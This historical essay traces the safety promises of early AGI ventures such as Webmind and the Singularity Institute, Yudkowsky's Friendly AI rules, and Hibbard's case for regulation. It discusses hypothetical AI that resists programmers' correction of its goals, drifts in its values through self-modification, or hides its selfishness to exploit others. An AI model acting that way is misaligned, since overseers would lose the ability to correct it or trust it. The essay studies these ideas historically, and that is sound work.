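# What the AGI startups of the 2000s promised about safety, and what became of the promises

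## The small ventures that set out to build general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across most domains, as people can. Around 2000, a few small ventures with little money and almost no standing in academic computer science set out to build it. Their founders expected success to change the world quickly and perhaps dangerously, and several said publicly what they would do about the danger. Some only predicted that a very clever machine would be kind. Others described safety features the machine would have, or things their company would not do, and a few tried to put their intentions into binding terms.

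One of the ventures later went bankrupt, several changed their product or their funders, and two became part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. None had built AGI by then, so their safety promises first had to last through the ordinary changes that small companies go through.

### A complaint about narrow AI

By the late 1990s most AI researchers worked on one problem at a time. A famous success was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Peter Voss, an engineer who had built up a software company in South Africa before turning to AI, later told Intel's podcast InTechnology that the intelligence in Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer play good chess. The computer could do nothing else, not even play checkers.

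Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills a mind needs to acquire knowledge in any domain. A system with general intelligence has to learn on its own, direct its learning towards goals, and adjust as the goals and its surroundings change. On this view, how much a machine knows is a poor measure of its general intelligence. Voss therefore thought little of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to enter millions of common-sense facts into a database, because Cyc could not acquire knowledge for itself. He conceded that generality limits performance on specific tasks, writing that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

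The machines were modest. One of Voss's proposed tests put a simulated creature in a maze, where it had to learn which objects helped it and which got in its way. Voss admitted that other people's programs had done such things many times, but he thought that doing several of them without task-specific programming was new.

### Where the name came from

Four people have some claim to the term AGI, and their accounts are mostly consistent. The earliest known user is Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who prepared a paper on future weapons for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) uses the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military job. They need not be conscious.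 Gubrud worried that automated arms production would tempt rival states to strike first, and he wanted treaties and inspections to prevent this. The startup founders worried more about the goals the machine itself would have.

Gubrud's usage did not spread. The term came into circulation through a book that Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, was editing with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 they had the provisional title *Real AI*, thought it too provocative, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it made everyone else's work "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has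 one. He was not very fond of the new term either, since no real intelligence is fully general and "intelligence" has no settled definition. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

Voss, by contrast, said on InTechnology that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the phrase "artificial general intelligence" together in 2002. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Peter Voss*, dates this to 2001, but the papers of the time favour 2002. *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss, 2001), a December advertisement for staff and investors, refers to a "general intelligence software engine" and "artificial cognition" but does not use the phrase. By August 2002 Voss was presenting his essay as a chapter of a forthcoming book, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the same title for the book. The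 phrase therefore seems to have been in the book's subtitle before it became the title. Legg is the person most likely to have suggested it. Goertzel has credited both Legg and Voss with part of the reasoning, a parallel with the "g factor" that psychologists infer from IQ tests, so it is plausible that Voss had a share in choosing the phrase, though not an equal one.

Goertzel and Voss both date the book to 2005, but Springer published it at the end of 2006. By then the phrase had become a rallying term for people who, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, were frustrated with the state of their field. For a while it also had a narrower meaning, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* describes as a style of design, associated above all with Goertzel, that combines different kinds of modules in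 one system.

### Why they started companies

Voss used a calculation to explain why hardly anyone was trying to build general intelligence. Of all the people working in AI, he wrote, 80% did not believe in general intelligence at all. Of those who did, 80% thought a human-level machine was impossible or very far off. Of the remainder, 80% worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those still left had a poor conceptual framework. That left 0.16% of the field. Voss called this a caricature with more than a grain of truth in it. He thought this was partly because institutions pressed researchers towards specialised work with quick results, and partly because the subject was unfashionable and so got little money, which kept new people away.

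A university post was therefore an awkward place to build AGI, and a company was the obvious alternative for those who, like Voss, thought a small team could do it. He held that existing hardware was good enough for practical AGI given the right design, that cheap prototypes could prove the idea, and that heavy spending would come only later, when scaling the system up to human level. Meanwhile, investors could put money into something with nearer-term uses. Goertzel left academic life for Webmind. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) records that he helped the company raise $21 million from angel and venture investors while it developed software to predict markets from text, classify documents and recommend web pages.

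Money specifically for AGI was much scarcer. In Goertzel's list of grants, the first labelled as AGI research is $100,000 from the financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2001, and the next begins in 2008. In between, he lived largely on contract work. Voss saw early that relying on commercial work was risky. He listed commercial considerations that "hijack a project's direction" among the ways an AGI project can fail, and he put his own firm's commercial work on a separate track from its research.

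The seven ventures that matter here differed a good deal in who paid for them.

| Venture | Founders | Dates | Legal form | Main source of money | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind (at first Intelligenesis) | Ben Goertzel and partners | 1997–2001 | Corporation | Angel and venture investors | Defunct |
| Singularity Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | 2000 on | Nonprofit | Donations | Active as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its name since 2013 |
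| Novamente | Ben Goertzel | 2001 on | Limited liability company | Software contracts with firms and government agencies | Goertzel still listed himself as chairman in 2021; he launched the open-source project OpenCog from it in 2008 |
| Adaptive AI | Peter Voss | 2001–2017 | Corporation | Private investment | Defunct; Voss's later company Aigo.ai sells chatbots |
| Numenta | Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky, Dileep George | 2005 on | Corporation | Its founders and private investors | Independent company |
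| DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | 2010 on | British private limited company | Venture capital, then Google | Google subsidiary since 2014 |
| Vicarious | D. Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | 2010–2022 | Corporation | Venture capital and wealthy individuals | Alphabet bought it in 2022 |

Two of the starting dates are open to dispute. Goertzel dates his job at Webmind from 1997, when the company was still called Intelligenesis, while 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* lists the company with the date 1998 in a sketch of Legg's career, which may be the year Legg joined. The Lifeboat Foundation says Voss ran Adaptive AI from 2002, but his advertisement of 10 December 2001 describes a company he had already started, under a tentative name. The other dates are less doubtful. Yudkowsky, in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, his blueprint for bringing about superhuman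 intelligence, says the Institute was created in July 2000. Edge's *Shane Legg* confirms the year Google bought DeepMind.

### Seed AI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

Three ideas explain why people with a handful of programmers felt obliged to talk about the fate of mankind.

A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own program repeatedly. Its makers write only a small core of abilities and let the system develop the rest. Voss described two phases. In the first, programmers code the basic skills the system needs to pick up a large stock of knowledge. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. A small company could hope to compete because the system would do most of the work.

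A hard takeoff might follow, meaning a very fast rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), until some physical limit intervenes. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy gains go first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. The speed of the rise depends on whether the next improvement is easier or harder for a cleverer system to make, and nobody in 2000 had evidence on that.

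Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist then about twenty, was sure that AI would surpass human intelligence suddenly. In an August 1999 message headed *Re: Singularity?*, he imagined open-source code for a seed AI, one designed to improve itself, loose on the internet with access to a molecular manufacturing laboratory. He wrote that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". The philosopher Max More found it curious that people assumed an immediate jump from human-level to superhuman machines, and Yudkowsky replied at length in *Singularity Analysis*. The economist Robin Hanson pressed a related doubt for years. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that improvements come from many parties who trade and copy them, so one project was unlikely to outrun the whole world.

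Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be benevolent to people. He capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish this technical property from ordinary friendliness. An AGI without Friendliness need not hate anyone to be dangerous. As the LessWrong Wiki explains, its values could be so alien to ours that it would see no point in much of what people do, and that alone would make it a large risk to human survival.

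Together, the three imply that safety has to come first. Software companies normally release a product, watch it fail and repair it, which works because the failures are small and the engineers remain in charge. In a hard takeoff, a system might go from too weak to matter to too strong to correct within days. It would also be rewriting itself according to the goals it already had, and it would have no reason to accept a correction to them. A flaw at the start might therefore become permanent, or grow through value drift, the gradual change in a system's goals as it modifies itself. Anyone who believed this had to settle the goals before the system worked, which meant designing safeguards for a machine whose workings nobody yet knew. A founder who expected slow progress could reasonably wait until there was something to test, so a company's silence on safety in 2002 may reflect a different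 forecast rather than carelessness.

People who believed in a hard takeoff could favor either haste or restraint, depending on whether they expected a more intelligent mind to be benevolent automatically. When Yudkowsky set up a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999, its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave their common aim as bringing about the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "as fast as possible". Haste made sense if the new intelligence would be good, since every day of delay would then be a loss.

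### SL4

These arguments took place largely on SL4, a public mailing list that began in 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. SL4 also had a chat room, where a dozen or more people were always present, according to its web page. Many of them also regularly visited the chat rooms of the Extropians, a movement enthusiastic about life extension, nanotechnology and AI.

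Entrepreneurs took part from the beginning. In March 2000 a member posted a newspaper report about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might lead to something like human extinction. Greg A (2000), chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied that he had an answer, which involved the technology his firm was developing. Goertzel was more forthcoming about the risks. On 1 October 2000 he replied from his company address to a message headed "Ben what are your views and concerns", and the next day Brian Atkins (2000), co-founder of the Singularity Institute, copied the reply into an argument about AI risk elsewhere.

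These ventures drew on a very small circle of people. Legg worked for Goertzel, gave the field its name, and later co-founded DeepMind. Pennachin ran research at Webmind and then became chief technology officer of Novamente. Voss recruited among the Extropians and called Novamente probably the closest project to his own, though he thought its hand-coded reasoning would run into the old problems of symbolic AI. He and Yudkowsky both wrote chapters for Goertzel's book. In 2001, when the Institute published its advice to companies building AGI, Voss wrote a commentary on it, and he was later interviewed for the Institute's series. Dileep George helped to found Numenta and, five years later, Vicarious.

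A founder who made a claim about safety could expect informed questions within a day from people who had read his papers and in some cases worked for him, though none of them could make him do anything. The same few people carried the same arguments from one venture to the next, so the seven ventures were not seven separate experiments. Posting on the SL4 mailing list eventually stopped and much of the discussion moved to the website LessWrong, but the SL4 archive is still online.

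## The rules proposed for AGI companies in 2001, and how to tell whether a promise was kept

The founders who argued on SL4 had no common standard for what a careful company should do about safety. The Singularity Institute offered one in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Four printed pages of this nearly book-length treatise (section 5.7.2) cover what commercial AI projects should do and how the Institute might help them. A draft circulated in April, and the finished version came out on 15 June.

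### One stage ahead

Yudkowsky asked less of a company than of a nonprofit. The Institute meant to build a seed AI that would surpass human intelligence, so he thought it should aim for "supersaturated Friendliness", meaning as much safety structure and moral teaching as a mind at that level could usefully hold. It should add them at least two stages before the AI needed them, and attempt even the last tenth of the functionality, which takes nine tenths of the effort. A company had products to maintain, and its researchers might not be free to spend much time on Friendliness. The company also might not want a very scrupulous machine. Yudkowsky gave the example of a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive about layoffs in case they are unFriendly.

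He therefore proposed two lighter rules for companies. The first covered structure, meaning how an AI represents its goals and accepts changes to them. A company should add each structural feature one stage before the AI needs it to grow safely. The second covered content, meaning what programmers teach the AI about good and bad actions. A company should implement the 10% of this content that gives 90% of the benefit.

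The rules were meant to ensure "forwards compatibility". Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he thought its successors might, and he wanted companies to avoid designs they would later have to discard. He proposed that a company keep all its AI's goals in one system, in a form the AI could read and refer to. It is much easier for programmers to turn such goals into separate automatic drives later than to do the reverse.

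The obvious weakness of the rules is that a company could decide for itself whether they applied. Yudkowsky addressed them to any commercial effort that "seriously believes" it has a serious chance of eventually exceeding human intelligence, so a founder with modest expectations was exempt. He also let the company judge what stage its AI had reached and which tenth of the content mattered most, and he did not ask it to report to anybody.

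### The three structural features

Yudkowsky's names for the features are forbidding, but the ideas behind them are fairly simple.

External reference semantics means that the AI treats its highest goals as guesses about something outside itself. Suppose an AI is instead certain of its three goals, and a programmer wants to delete the third. If the AI allows this, its future self will pursue only the other two. The AI will resist because that future is worse, by its current goals, than one in which it keeps pursuing all three. An AI that is uncertain about its goals has a reason to listen, because the programmer's correction is evidence about what the goals should have been.

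Yudkowsky worked through the numbers for one case. The AI starts out 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It believes that programmers condemn an unFriendly action nine times in ten, and condemn a Friendly one by mistake only once in ten thousand. If a programmer now types that the action is unFriendly, the probability that it really is unFriendly becomes

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%

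One sentence from the programmer is enough to overturn the AI's opinion. In the same example, programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than good ones, so their silence raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90% to about 95%. Yudkowsky noted that he had not intended this.

The rules called for this feature once an AI could resist changes to its goals, or could form the idea that it ought to protect them. He thought programmers could add it to any existing system that stored its goals explicitly, so a company could have complied in 2001.

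Shaper/anchor semantics concerns where the programmers' moral judgements come from. "Shapers" are the deeper principles behind a particular verdict. If someone proposed that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half, most of us would refuse, because we see no reason for the difference and consider people moral equals. An AI that had learned only the verdict could not extend it to new cases, and would not notice when a programmer reasoned badly. "Anchors" are provisional labels that let programmers mark an action as bad before they can fully explain why. The AI is then supposed to look for the reason. An AI needed some of this as soon as its decisions began to depend on where its goals came from, and all of it before it made real moral judgements of its own.

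Causal validity semantics means that the AI understands itself as the product of a process that may have gone wrong. A typist who means to write "friendly" but sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects it, because the "q" was unintended. An AI with this feature would treat a bug in its own code the same way and could also accept that its makers had designed its whole goal system badly. The trigger for this feature was the AI's ability to conceive of a "philosophical crisis", in which it suspects that its programmers were fundamentally wrong about its purpose, at a stage where such a crisis could do harm.

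The one-stage rule looks hard to follow for this feature. Yudkowsky said that programmers cannot build the feature into an AI until the AI knows that its code exists and where the code came from. An AI that knows this much may already be close to doubting its makers, which would leave a company little time to comply.

All three features had to be working by the time an AI had any real general intelligence. The triggers were all capabilities of the machine rather than dates, product launches or sums of money, so a company whose software stayed primitive might never reach the later ones.

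Yudkowsky admitted that if a commercial project that had followed the lighter rules found itself in a hard takeoff, it would still have a great deal of work to do before it was even nominally ready. The AI would have to hold back while the programmers caught up. He thought a short delay might not be enough, in which case the project might have to accept the social risks of a long one. He also suggested a simple alarm for primitive self-improving systems. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day, a counter should page the programmers, save the program and shut it down once it had made 50,000 within 24 hours. The counter had to run at every improvement, since a lot can happen in an hour. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, but it is probably the measure in the treatise that a startup could most easily have promised and an outsider could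 most easily have checked.

### The adviser and the Guidelines

A company might hesitate to show its designs to the Institute, which hoped to write its own AGI. Yudkowsky was the Institute's only expert on Friendliness, but he expected to lead its AGI project and so could not sign non-disclosure agreements. He proposed a "Friendship Evangelist", an adviser who would see all the Institute's research on Friendliness but take no part in development. This adviser could therefore sign any agreement a company required. The Institute hoped to employ at least one when it had the money and people. A search found no record of an appointment, only this proposal.

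Meanwhile Yudkowsky offered to advise without signing anything. He had been doing this informally before the treatise came out. In a message to the Extropians, he mentioned trading comments with Goertzel on SL4, and hoped to persuade him either that a very fast takeoff was likely or that it made sense to overdesign for one. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, warmly endorsed the finished treatise, though he objected to making Friendliness an AI's supreme goal.

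The Institute also issued a much shorter document, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, with the treatise as background. The Guidelines listed design recommendations, including features that might soon become necessary for forward compatibility. The best evidence of their wording is a 2003 critique that discusses some of them by number. The third recommendation dealt with changes to an AI's highest goals, the fifth required the AI to model the process that had created it, and the seventh relied on the idea of a "mistaken" goal or action. These recommendations correspond fairly closely to the structural features of the treatise.

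McCullagh (2001) reported in the Wired News article *Making HAL Your Pal* that Yudkowsky wanted the Guidelines eventually to match those of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. Under Foresight's rules, tiny self-copying machines must not replicate outside a laboratory, and only companies that accepted the rules should receive nanotechnology hardware. The second rule would have given suppliers some power over careless firms. The Singularity Institute had nothing similar to withhold, since anyone could buy a computer.

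The Institute also had little prestige to offer. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that reaching reasonable intelligence would be the hard part and that making the result friendly would be relatively easy. One well-known researcher told McCullagh that the treatise was worthless speculation and asked to hear from the Institute when it had running code. In an email published in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky replied that the Institute had never pretended to have code and was begging for the money to write some. But he had told McCullagh that its ideas were close to code level and that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement them.

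### Hibbard's case for a law

Yudkowsky did not want governments to make the rules compulsory. In the treatise, he argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get Friendliness right. He thought a review board could help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and that the board would meanwhile impose its ideas on all the more competent projects. He expected Congress to demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he considered unworkable.

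He also doubted that a court could tell whether a company had complied. An inspector might confirm that a system had external reference semantics, but could hardly verify that the programmers had been honest with themselves about their motives. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, under which a programmer who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's work.

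Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, thought this naive about power. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), posted to SL4 and another mailing list on 9 May, he argued that researchers would not choose an AI's values. An idealist with a $5,000 computer might make the breakthrough, but the dangerous machines would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would make them value profit, and governments would make them value political and military power. He thought only a public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone else, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. He compared this to the laws on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

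He also complained that the Guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. A wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself and still claim to have followed every recommendation.

Yudkowsky answered the next day. He did not expect anyone to destroy the world on purpose, but worried that people would do it by accident because they did not understand what they were building. No guidelines he could write, he said, would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He had never meant the Guidelines to make programmers act against their will, and thought it hopeless to force Friendly AI on someone who opposed it. He also rejected two assumptions he saw in Hibbard's proposal: that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that government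 workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

On 26 May Hibbard answered further objections from the list. Several people doubted that officials could understand the designs. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would in any case bear the burden of proving their systems safe. Others worried that regulation would slow honest projects and leave AI development to outlaws. Hibbard thought that having to hide large computers and skilled staff would slow the outlaws too, and that an alarmed public might pay for a safe AI project on the scale of the defence budget. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that the democracies would cooperate and develop AI first.

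Goertzel thought the dispute depended mainly on the speed of takeoff. There would be time for regulation and careful peer review if AI arrived gradually, but not if it arrived in a rush. He guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

The two sides hardly differed, though, on the startups of the day. Even Hibbard, the main advocate of a law in this argument, believed that real machine intelligence was decades away and conceded that regulating the experiments of 2003 would be counter-productive. He would not yet have regulated Novamente or Adaptive AI.

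Hibbard's complaint about vague terms held up better than his politics did on SL4. Yudkowsky admitted in his reply that the treatise was incomplete. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the Institute's newer theory with removing the undefined terms, though he thought it still neglected politics. In another argument with Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. Anyone who let the rules drop is therefore harder to blame, because a company that had kept to them since 2001 would by then have been following a design its author no longer believed in.

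### Four kinds of statement and four outcomes

Because there was no regulator, later readers have to work out whether a company kept its word. They first need to establish how much the company committed to. Public statements about safety fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What the venture states | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AGI will turn out safe | Nothing, since a forecast obliges nobody to act |
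| Design claim | The system has, or will have, a given safety feature | A system that reaches the relevant stage without the feature |
| Conduct promise | The venture will do something, or refrain from it | Acting otherwise when the occasion arises |
| Binding rule | A contract, charter or board power requires something | A violation that somebody else has the power to act on |

Yudkowsky's belief that the best researchers would handle Friendliness well is a forecast. A company would be making a design claim if it announced that it had built in external reference semantics, and a conduct promise if it said it would shut its program down after 50,000 improvements in a day. If its investors could enforce the shutdown under their contract, that would be a binding rule. The Institute's advice to companies is none of these until a company adopts it, because the Institute can't make commitments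 on a company's behalf.

A commitment counts as kept only if the venture gave up something to honour it, such as money, time or a customer. Otherwise, a firm that never built an AGI could claim credit for not misusing one. A commitment is revised if the venture openly changed it, lapsed if the venture silently dropped it, and untested if the capability or event that would have triggered it never came. The same categories apply to forecasts, except that a forecast cannot be kept.

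Hibbard predicted that researchers with breakthrough ideas would sell them to wealthy organisations. Yudkowsky replied, "SIAI is a nonprofit, and I am not for sale at any price." The first half of that sentence describes a legal form. American law forbids a charity to distribute its surplus to private owners, and the authorities can enforce this, but the rule doesn't govern how anyone builds an AI. The second half is a promise about conduct, which would be tested if someone offered to buy him. Nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone had, so on that evidence the promise is untested. A letter in which he turned down a rich buyer would change the verdict to kept. If he had instead taken the money and never mentioned the promise again, it would have lapsed.

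Some cases will be harder to judge. A founder may put a forecast and a promise into one sentence, and the two then need separate verdicts. A promise may also go untested for years and then lapse when a new owner removes it from the website.

### The limits of the record

Many of the documents have moved, changed or disappeared. The current edition of *Creating Friendly AI* links to a copy of the Guidelines that the Internet Archive saved in July 2011. That edition is dated 2001 but gives the Institute's later web address, so somebody has edited it since, if only in small ways. The passage on Congress that Hibbard cited as section 4.2.1 is now section 6.2.1. Company websites are a worse problem, because a bankrupt firm has no successor with a reason to keep its old pages online.

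Records often survive because one of the participants saved them. Hibbard's university web page is a convenient place to read the 2003 debate, but he chose which messages to link and wrote the comments that introduce them, so it is useful to check the page against the full SL4 archive.

Founders who wrote a lot are also heavily overrepresented in the record. Yudkowsky's treatise alone ran to about 740 kilobytes of text, and Goertzel wrote constantly. Simply counting broken promises would penalize founders for being open, because someone who publishes that much makes many statements that can later prove false or lapse, while a founder who said two sentences about safety in ten years has almost nothing to break.

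Interviews given years later need particular care. Voss and the people around him could not agree afterwards on whether the term AGI dated from 2001 or 2002, even though they had little to gain from getting the date wrong. A founder also has something to gain from recalling that he always worried about safety. A document from the time is therefore better evidence than a recollection, though a late interview is good evidence of what the founder thought when he gave it.

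Missing records are the hardest evidence to interpret. If no safety statement from a company survives, the company may never have made one or the page may be gone, so it is fair to say only that none has been found. The lack of any record of a Friendship Evangelist at work is just as ambiguous. The Institute may never have had the money for the post, in which case the plan went untested, or it may have lost interest and let the plan lapse. Somebody may even have done the job quietly, though that seems unlikely, since an adviser bound by non-disclosure agreements would have left very little to find.

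## Webmind: what bankruptcy did to a company's ideas about AI morality

Webmind closed ten weeks before Yudkowsky published the finished version of his advice to companies, so it can't be faulted for ignoring that advice. Its founders had incorporated it as Intelligenesis in August 1997. They wanted to build a program, also named Webmind, that would read the internet, understand much of it and post its findings there. Goertzel expected many such programs, and he hoped they would give rise to a "global brain", an intelligence spread across the world's computers and the people using them. He had fairly detailed ideas about how Webminds would treat people and one another, but hardly any of these ideas seem to have reached the people who paid for the work.

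### Goertzel's answer to SL4

A member of SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI, or about people using AI in evil or shortsighted ways. Goertzel replied on 1 October 2000 that he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil "due to its own purely AI motivations", and that he worried more about evil people using it. He argued that animals are aggressive because they evolved among predators and prey, whereas AI systems on the internet would grow up serving people and prosper by being useful. He did not know what would happen once they stopped being mainly servants.

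He attached a long excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, in which he was less confident. With something this new, he wrote, "it would be easy to slip up and create a disaster", though he also wondered whether anyone's actions would make much difference. His intuition was that things would turn out well, but he was unsure how much it was worth. He wrote that Webminds would be useful but also autonomous, and would pursue their own goals and happiness. He also asked how likely they were to sit around exchanging encrypted messages about how to make the human race obsolete sooner.

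The excerpt also weakens his evolutionary argument. In it, Webminds reproduce (usually with two parents), choose their partners carefully, and develop an "instinct" for looking after their young because those that do leave more successful offspring. If selection can produce a parental instinct in software, it can presumably also produce ruthless competition for resources, even without predation.

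Atkins passed the message to Eugene Leitl, who wanted a temporary halt to AI work. He told Leitl that the Singularity Institute should be the least of his worries because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which Webmind used extensively.

### Compassion and the selfish Webmind

Goertzel proposed that programmers make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise whenever it sensed that the others it dealt with were happy. Happiness in his design was a quantity inside the program, and the program would choose its actions to increase it.

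He did not want this to be the only motive, because a network of programs that cared only about pleasing each other would be a community of "morons" babbling in ignorant bliss. Webminds would also gain happiness from discovering patterns and satisfying users, and would pay each other for intelligent answers. He expected that, with these motives, compassion would make the whole network more intelligent, because each Webmind would have a reason to give the others its best answers and share resources with them. He reported that the company's simulations supported this but gave no figures, and the company had not yet built a large network to test it on.

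He saw himself that the main difficulty was selfishness. A selfish Webmind in a compassionate population would take help without giving any, and could "make itself king". Other people would notice how well this worked and release their own selfish Webminds, until the compassionate society dissolved.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a compassionate Webmind uses 1 unit of computing time a day to help another, which gains 3 units from the help. If all the Webminds are compassionate, each has a net gain of 2 units a day. A lone selfish newcomer gains 3, because it receives help without giving any. As selfishness spreads, each individual still does better by being selfish, even though nobody gains anything once they all are.

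Goertzel considered two remedies. One was "benevolent fascism", a global authority that would let only compassionate Webminds onto the net. He rejected it because nobody owns the net. That left ostracism, in which compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when a deal would benefit them in the short term. In the invented example, if the others recognise and refuse a selfish Webmind with probability *p*, its expected gain falls to 3(1 − *p*), and selfishness is no longer an advantage once *p* exceeds one third.

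Goertzel doubted that Webminds could keep recognising selfishness reliably. Selfish Webminds would learn which signs gave them away and hide them, much as people fake expressions and tones of voice. Some compassionate ones would look selfish and suffer for it, which reminded him of his five miserable years in middle school and high school. In the example, if compassionate Webminds wrongly refuse each other a quarter of the time, their gain drops from 2 units to 1.5, and they must catch more than half of the selfish ones for ostracism to work. Outcasts might also band together around their own idea of goodness, and each camp might try to wipe out the other in the name of what it considers good.

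Goertzel thought war unlikely because Webminds could change so quickly. Within a decade or so they might be rewriting their own code, and a Webmind with violent impulses could rewire itself to remove them. But it could remove its compassion in the same way, and he had just explained why that would be advantageous. His answer therefore left the system open to value drift, with an incentive to drift in the wrong direction.

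None of this committed the company to much. The expectation that AI would not turn evil by itself is a forecast. The compassion scheme is a weak design claim, because Goertzel explained how one could build a compassionate Webmind but did not promise that every Webmind would be compassionate. The Webminds, not the company, were to do the ostracizing. Goertzel did not say what Webmind Inc. would do if its programs behaved badly, or whether it would hold back a release, so the message contains no conduct promise or binding rule.

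### What the investors and customers bought

A week after the company closed, Goertzel gave a long and unusually frank account of its finances in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). The company had six co-founders. Its seed money came in early 1998 from the family of one of them, Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who became the first chief executive. The money would last about three months, too little time to finish a thinking machine, so the founders planned to support themselves by using parts of the machine to predict financial markets from the news.

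A Wall Street Journal column about the company then brought in enough money from wealthy readers to last another half-year or so. A loan from a friend kept the company going until early 1999, when it received its first venture capital, from a small Chicago firm. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before the payroll cheques had to go out.

According to Goertzel, only a few of these investors understood the project, and most were betting on clever people during a boom. One partner at the Chicago firm recommended the company as a cocktail-party investment, because if it failed, people could say they had been "in on a really interesting swindle". Someone who invests on that basis is unlikely to ask how the machine will treat people, and Goertzel did not mention anyone who did.

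The sales material was about money too. *WebMind*, an early white paper by Goertzel, described the software as "business intelligence". The trade journalist John Rogers reported the company's claim that adding Webmind's analysis of text to five trading models had raised their profits by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. In April 1999 Intelligenesis (1999) announced a new chief executive, Andy Siciliano, a former senior executive at Swiss Bank Corporation. In the press release, the company promised customers a "dramatic boost to the bottom line" and said version 1.0 would be out by the end of the year. Neither Rogers's report nor the press release mentions safety, though a bank buying a market-prediction tool in 1999 had no particular reason to ask about the tool's ethics.

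Siciliano brought his own and his associates' money, and the staff eventually grew to about 130, including 60 in Brazil. But the market predictor was almost impossible to sell, because so many frauds and self-deceivers were already offering such systems. The company turned to sorting text, first messages about shares and later documents of any kind. It found a few customers, including the American office of a large Swiss bank.

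This change of product probably affected the compassion scheme more than anything an investor demanded. The text classifier used pieces of the AI engine's code and word relationships the engine had derived, but it did not contain the engine. It had no goals or happiness, so there was nothing in it to make compassionate, and the company did not have to remove a safety feature to sell it.

Goertzel told SL4 that the technical staff's mailing list had carried several long threads on morality, mixed in with bug reports and new employees' questions about Java. He thought that in many areas these threads went far deeper than the public discussions of the global brain. Still, nobody seems to have turned them into company policy. *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues from the company's last weeks, lists six divisions, from AI development to operations, and gives none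 of them responsibility for safety. Its table of contents has no chapter on morality, though the company showed the full manuscript only to selected people who had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Their delivery schedule is more troubling. It had seven releases, and the last, due in December 2003, would analyse and optimise its own source code. Yudkowsky most wanted companies to prepare for this stage, but the schedule included no safeguard against a bad rewrite. *Digital Intuition* did point out that developers could look inside the engine's mind and see how it did what it had learned to do. This might have helped them check its motives, but the paper recommended it as a way to extract rules for commercial software.

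### The money runs out

At the start of 2001, the team completed version 0.5 of the engine, the first in which all the modules worked together. It had over 750,000 lines of Java and hundreds of interacting settings, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Version 1.0, once promised for 1999, was now due in 2002.

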